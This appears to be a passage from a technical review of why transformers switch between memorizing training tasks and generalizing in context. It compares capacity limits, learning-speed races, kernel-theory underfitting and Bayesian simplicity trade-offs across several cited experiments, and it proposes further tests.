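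The time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on D. Each of its two attention steps is of little use without the other, so the loss plateaus until both have begun to develop. In a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues traced the slow initial progress to weak regularities in the data. For instance, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Memorizing slows as D increases, so with enough chains the induction head forms first.

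They tested the explanation by changing how fast the network learned each competing solution. When they reduced the training signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth, the boundary roughly doubled. When they gave the network the true identity of each chain, memorizing became faster and the boundary rose about tenfold.

Slowing one circuit is the cleaner test because it changes neither the data nor what the network can represent. The loss gap and each solution's complexity stay the same, so the posterior over solutions would not change. Supplying the chain's identity is less clean because it also makes memorizing simpler and more accurate, so a trade-off account would also predict more memorizing.

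Learning speed affects where the boundary lies, but the experiment does not rule out other factors, and loss may be one of them. Recognizing a chain from single states becomes less reliable as D grows, while the accuracy of generalizing from pairs does not depend on D. The single-state memorizer therefore has the lower training loss at low D, and the induction head has the lower loss at higher D.

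### An upper boundary set by capacity?

The lower boundary determines whether a network generalizes from pairs at all. The time before it stops doing so is proportional to 1/(7,000 − D)², which suggests a second boundary at D = 7,000, above which the network never stops. Gibson and colleagues measured this time from the appearance of the induction head until the network's training loss fell below that of the best pair-generalizing predictor, a level it can reach only by memorizing.

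The researchers estimated both the limit of 7,000 chains and the exponent of 2 from a fit that also included an offset, using the median of four runs at each D. No one can observe an infinite waiting time, so the evidence is how fast the interval grows before the limit.

For a second estimate, they counted a chain as memorized if the network predicted its sequences at least 0.001 nats better than the pair-generalizing predictor did. They chose this margin because the scores of networks trained on unlimited chains varied by about that much by chance. When trained on more than about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them. Extending the downward trend in a straight line suggests that the memorized share reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

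The two extrapolated estimates agree reasonably well. For 6,000 chains, however, the power law predicts that the network would eventually begin to memorize, while the straight line predicts that it would memorize nothing. The straight line is also a strong assumption, because a network with room for exactly 500 chains could memorize 10% of 5,000 and 5% of 10,000, and the share it memorized would shrink without reaching zero.

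In Gibson and colleagues' simplified network, removing one layer from the part that turns the task vector into probabilities lowered the limit tenfold. Enlarging the task vector raised the limit steeply, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs barely changed it. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right probabilities rather than recognizing the chain. But each test run stopped after 400,000 steps, so a solution that the network could represent but learned too slowly would also have counted as beyond its capacity.

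A rough count shows how differently the capacity explanation fits the three studies. The table compares the number of parameters with the number of values needed to describe all the tasks. The parameter counts are estimated from layer sizes, except for the study by Carroll and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Tasks at the boundary | Values to store | Parameters per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
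| Raventós and colleagues, small | 0.2 million | 2,048–4,096 | 16,000–33,000 | 6–12 |
| Raventós and colleagues, base | 1.6 million | 16,384–32,768 | 131,000–262,000 | 6–12 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2.65 million | 128–362 | 1,000–2,900 | 900–2,600 |
| Gibson and colleagues | 0.09 million | 7,000 | 630,000 | 0.15 |

In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the threshold rose about eightfold when the network had eight times as many parameters, as expected if capacity sets the limit. For the Markov chains, a network could store about seven values per parameter only very imprecisely, so a limit near 7,000 is plausible. By contrast, the networks of Carroll and colleagues had more than enough capacity for a few hundred tasks. Their smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play some part, but a lack of capacity alone is unlikely to explain why networks with 362 tasks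 never memorized.

The two groups also defined their boundaries differently. Carroll and colleagues used the network's behaviour at the end of training, whereas Raventós and colleagues used whether extra data moved the network towards or away from memorizing. A network can still follow ridge regression at the end of a run while slowly moving towards memorizing.

If limited capacity kept the network from memorizing well, the generalizing solution would have the lower loss, so its persistence would be consistent with the trade-off. Its persistence conflicts with the trade-off only if the network could represent a better memorizing solution but training does not find it.

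### An infinite delay or a very long one

The time-to-transience formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives a finite time for every finite D with a positive loss gap, whereas the power law of Gibson and colleagues becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. An illustration with both times set to 1 at 1,000 tasks shows how hard the two are to distinguish. It assumes that the finite time grows as D³, as in the earlier example, where doubling D multiplied the time by eight.

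| D | Time that diverges at 7,000 | Time that grows as D³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 64 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 216 |
| 6,900 | 3,600 | 329 |
| 8,000 | Never | 512 |

Over most of this range, the time that stays finite grows faster than the one that diverges, so a delay that rises steeply with D is not evidence of a limit. A limit requires the growth rate itself to keep increasing. A 1% rise in D lengthens the diverging time by about 0.3% at 1,000 tasks, 2% at 3,500 and 12% at 6,000, whereas it always lengthens a time that grows as D³ by about 3%. Measuring the delay at several closely spaced values of D between 4,000 and 7,000 would distinguish the curves better than measuring it at a few values spread over a wide range.

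Another test would be to train a network on 8,000 chains, which is more than the proposed limit of 7,000. If the network clearly memorized some of them, the proposed limit would be wrong. If it memorized none, the limit could be right, or training could still have been too short. The learning rate would have to follow the same schedule at every D, because a slower schedule can delay the switch by itself.

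Researchers should measure memorization separately for each task, since an average relative distance of 0.3 could mean slight memorization of every task or complete memorization of a few. They should also test the network on its training tasks, because good performance on new tasks doesn't prove that it has memorized nothing. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) found that a single transformer can retrieve stored tasks for familiar sequences and use a largely separate internal representation to generalize to new ones.

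The most direct way to test whether capacity or learning prevents memorization would be to start above the threshold with a network that already memorizes. Researchers could help it by supplying the identity of each task, gradually remove this information, and then continue with ordinary training. If the network kept a lower training loss than the generalizing predictor, it would have enough capacity to memorize, and the path from the starting parameters would have to explain why ordinary training never reached this solution.

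## Could learning speed explain the same switches?

If the path training takes from the starting parameters can keep a network from reaching a better solution, it might also explain why the simpler solution comes first. A network could adopt the generalizing strategy just because training reaches it soonest, without any bias toward simplicity.

### A race between copying and memorizing

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer transformer to label items. Each context contained 100 labelled items, one identical to the target, so the network could copy its label. The D items in the training set also kept the same labels throughout training, so the network could memorize them instead. The networks memorized labels when D was far below 10,000 and copied them when D was far above it.

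In a simplified version of the network, one part copies, another memorizes, and their scores are added together. Both parts learn from whatever error remains, so copying develops more slowly as memorizing improves. If memorizing removes the error first, copying never develops.

The time needed to learn copying is proportional to the length of the context. Nguyen and Reddy separately measured how long the error lasts in a network that only memorizes, and this time grows as D^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold D that grows as the context length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The exponent measured in the transformers was 1.41. Doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Limited capacity does not explain this threshold, because the memorizing part could learn all the labels if it had enough time.

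The time to learn copying also depends exponentially on how strongly the network initially attends to matching items. Near the threshold, most networks therefore either learned to copy fairly early or never did, depending on their random starting points. A posterior does not predict this split, or the similar one among the Markov-chain networks near their boundary.

Speed does not explain why copying later disappears. In the simplified network, it disappears only if weight decay acts more strongly on the copying part than on the memorizing part. The best copying strength w then satisfies

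w × e^w = c/λ,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and c measures how much error memorizing leaves. With λ = 0.001, w falls from 5.2 to 0.6 as c falls from 1 to 0.001. This is still a trade-off between fit and a penalty, but the penalty applies to the size of the weights.

### A separate choice for each class

The theory of Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, also has two predictors, but a gate chooses between them for each input. One predictor keeps a table of labels, and the other uses the labels in the context. If an input has appeared n times and there are C possible labels, the table's average excess loss is about

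½ × (C − 1) × log(n)/n.

The context predictor's loss can't fall below a minimum that depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains. With enough data per class, the table can therefore become more accurate than the context predictor.

The gate learns to favour the predictor with the lower total loss so far on that input. Chan and colleagues prove that the gate's regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of examples. The gate's average loss therefore approaches that of the best fixed choice.

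This account resembles the Bayesian one in two ways. Multiplying the table's excess loss by n gives Schwarz's penalty for C − 1 free probabilities. The gate also adds up each predictor's losses during learning, as prequential coding does.

The predictions differ when some classes are more common than others. In one experiment, five common classes made up 90% of the examples and five rare classes made up the rest. The transformers stopped using the context sooner for the common classes, so for a time they used both strategies. To account for this, the hierarchical Bayesian formula would need a separate weight for each class.

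One result contradicts the theory of Chan and colleagues. With very noisy images of handwritten characters, networks trained to use stored labels never became more accurate than networks trained to use the context. The transformer still lost its ability to use the context as the training set grew.

### Strategies that share a circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that two strategies can help each other as well as compete. They trained two-layer transformers to label a third image given two labelled ones. The networks first copied the label of the matching image. Later they switched to a hybrid strategy, which recalls the label learned for the third image's class but works only if that label appears in the context.

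Both strategies use almost the same second layer. The switch comes from the first layer, where attention shifts from the previous item to the current one.

To test whether the shared layer helps copying, the researchers changed the labels in every context, so that only copying worked. Networks trained from scratch learned very slowly, but networks given a fixed second layer from one that had already switched to the hybrid strategy learned quickly. Copying therefore seems to appear early in ordinary training partly because the network is also learning the strategy that will replace it.

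A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid task helped only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Networks that had fully learned the hybrid strategy never learned to copy when the researchers moved them to the ordinary data. This result does not rule out a Bayesian explanation, because the sequences they had seen before the move were also evidence for the hybrid strategy.

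### Generalizing as unfinished memorizing

In Turnbull and Simon's kernel theory, the generalizing solution is approximately a partly learned version of the memorizing one, so transient generalization is a form of underfitting.

Each of the fixed functions that kernel regression combines has an eigenvalue, a number that depends on the kernel and the data. The model needs less data to learn functions with larger eigenvalues. In the simplest case, after n training examples it has learned a fraction

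nλ / (nλ + δ)

of a function's correct weight, where λ is the eigenvalue and δ is a constant that limits overfitting. If one function's eigenvalue is a thousandth of another's, it takes a thousand times as much data to learn.

In linear regression, the terms of the memorizing predictor are polynomials of the numbers in the context, and symmetry makes the even-degree terms zero.

| Degree | Main contribution to the prediction | Statistics of the training tasks involved |
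|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies the average training task | Mean |
| 3 | Estimates the current task from the context | Mean and spread |
| 5 | Begins to pull the estimate towards stored tasks | Skewness |
| 7 | Pulls it further | Fourth-order statistics |

The third-degree term is a crude form of regression. With a single hidden weight β and no noise, y × x equals βx², which averages to β if the inputs have variance 1. Averaging y × x over the context therefore estimates the hidden weight for any task, including a new one.

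The higher-degree terms depend on how the distribution of training tasks differs from a bell curve. A bell curve has no skewness or other such higher-order statistics, but any finite sample of tasks has some by chance. These statistics shrink roughly as 1/√D, where D is the number of tasks. On this account, more tasks help a network generalize because they bring the distribution closer to a bell curve.

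### Tests on kernels and transformers

Turnbull and Simon have no general proof of their method for finding the eigenvalues, but they checked it numerically. For four kernels, the predicted functions and eigenvalues closely matched those they computed from 25,600 contexts. The predicted learning curves also matched experiments with 1, 4, 16 and 256 tasks.

Exact kernel regression becomes too computationally demanding before it reaches the memorizing phase. With 16 tasks, the measured errors stop at 50,000 contexts, while the calculated curve continues to 10^12. Networks with fixed random features could train on more data, and their error on new tasks rose as they learned the fifth-degree terms. For both experiments, Turnbull and Simon designed a kernel without the even-degree terms so that the models would need less data.

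The most relevant test for the trade-off is the earlier transformer experiment, in which weaker fourth-order statistics delayed or prevented memorizing. The ordinary set of tasks was also slightly skewed, so comparisons with it don't fully isolate the effect of fourth-order statistics. The sets with reduced and with no fourth-order statistics each consisted of 128 weight lists and their negatives, so neither set was skewed, and the difference in results between them is better evidence that fourth-order statistics matter. The networks had no weight decay and a constant learning rate, so weight decay and changes in learning rate can't explain the difference.

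The hierarchical Bayesian model does not easily explain this result. Ridge regression's average squared error depends only on the mean and spread of the tasks, which were the same in all three sets, so its training loss is the same too. The memorizing predictor's loss should also be similar across the sets, because 16 examples with little noise are enough to identify one of 256 tasks. Its program is shorter for the symmetric sets, since it can store 128 lists and reverse their signs. Because the loss gap is nearly the same and the complexity penalty is smaller, the model predicts that networks will memorize the symmetric sets sooner, but they memorized them later or not at all.

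The truncation account does not fully describe the transformers either. With eight weights, 16 examples and this noise level, the best third-degree predictor leaves about 37% of the variance in the noise-free answers unexplained, compared with about 3% for ridge regression. The transformers approached ridge regression before they memorized, so they had learned more than the third-degree term. Turnbull and Simon suggest that networks able to adapt their features often learn a useful part of the fifth-degree term early.

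### Is "low degree first" a preference for simplicity?

Ordering terms by degree is one way to order them by complexity, and Turnbull and Simon call the generalizing solution a simpler version of the memorizing one. In their model, the order also has an exact Bayesian interpretation. If δ equals the noise variance, kernel regression gives the same predictions as the mean of a Gaussian process posterior, and each eigenvalue is the prior variance of a function's weight. High-degree functions have small prior variances, so the model needs more data before it gives them much weight.

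Underfitting and a simplicity prior are therefore two descriptions of the same calculation here. But this posterior has a single peak that moves gradually as data accumulate, instead of shifting between separate solutions.

The order in which the terms are learned also depends on the kernel. Turnbull and Simon assume that the kernel's coefficients fall steeply with degree, and their numerical checks support this for common kernels. A kernel with larger coefficients at high degrees could change this order.

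Degree and program length can also differ on which solutions count as complex. In the earlier run with four tasks, the memorizing predictor has a short program because its table contains only 12 numbers, yet the random-feature network did not memorize the tasks. For this network, the memorizing solution is complex because it has high-degree terms.

### When are speed and simplicity the same thing?

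Prequential coding treats a strategy as simpler if a network needs fewer examples to learn it, so "the simplest strategy comes first" means almost the same as "the strategy that needs the least data comes first." The remaining difference is that code length depends on the number of examples, while an explanation based on learning speed also depends on how many training steps the network takes.

Other measures define simplicity separately from learning speed. A program has the same length whether a network learns it quickly or slowly. The local learning coefficient depends on the loss around a finished solution, but Nguyen and Reddy trace the long delay before copying appears to a nearly flat region around the starting parameters.

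Even prequential code length can give the wrong order if strategies help each other. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, copying was slow to learn on its own, so it would have a long code if measured separately, as Marty and colleagues measured features. On ordinary data, copying appeared early because the hybrid strategy helped build the shared layer. A prediction from the separate code lengths could therefore put the hybrid strategy first.

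Cases where both strategies can reach the same loss may not offer a clean test. Chan and colleagues trained transformers on noiseless data in which the context always contained a relevant example, so the models could predict perfectly either by copying labels from the context or by recalling stored ones. On artificial data with one example per context, copying persisted through millions of training steps. On handwritten characters with two examples per context, it weakened after a few million steps but never fully disappeared.

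When two strategies have equal loss, a trade-off predicts that the network should keep the simpler one, while a race predicts that it should keep the one it learns faster. In the artificial task, copying was probably both simpler and faster to learn, because the only label in the context was always the right answer. The partial decline on handwritten characters is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues could not establish which strategy was more accurate during training, because a network trained only on relevant contexts may still store labels.

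Singh and colleagues created a similar case by making the matching image in the context identical to the image the network had to label. Copying then persisted in both small transformers and a 12-layer one. They argue that it persisted because it was faster to learn and no longer less accurate. An accuracy-complexity trade-off could explain the result equally well, since matching identical images is also a simpler task.

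### Changing speed without changing the strategies

To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to change how quickly a network learns a strategy without changing the strategy's final loss or complexity. Gibson and colleagues came close by slowing the development of one circuit, and they shifted the boundary between memorizing and generalizing. Three other experiments leave the final losses nearly unchanged and do not lengthen either strategy's program.

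| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy put equal numbers of the two labels in every context | Many more networks failed to learn copying, and the threshold D rose greatly |
| Singh and colleagues supplied a trained second layer | Networks learned copying much faster |
| Turnbull and Simon removed the fourth-order statistics of the tasks | Transformers did not memorize within the run |

The experiment with equal numbers of labels shows that a small detail of the data can affect a race. In an ordinary context, one label usually appears slightly more often, and the target is slightly more likely to have that label. This weak pattern pushes the network towards using the labels in the context. Balancing the labels removes the pattern, but a network that copies or memorizes perfectly still makes no errors. A trade-off based on loss and program length therefore predicts no change in the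 threshold.

These results are good evidence that program length does not determine when a network learns a strategy, but they do not rule out every measure of complexity. Balancing the labels would also lengthen the prequential code for copying, because networks would need more examples to learn it. Supplying a second layer leaves fewer parameters to learn, which could lower the local learning coefficient. None of the three groups measured either quantity.

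Learning speed alone also does not explain why one strategy replaces another. In Singh and colleagues' mathematical model, the slower strategy replaces the faster one only if it can reach a lower loss. Learning speed explains which strategy appears first, but the later switch requires a difference in achievable loss or a penalty such as weight decay.

Another experiment could slow memorization only temporarily. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) proposes weight forgetting to control whether networks use the context or stored information. Researchers could repeatedly erase stored information until the generalizing strategy had formed, then resume ordinary training. If forming first is enough to keep a strategy in place, the network should go on generalizing. If the trade-off determines the outcome, the network should still memorize the tasks once the evidence outweighs the complexity penalty.
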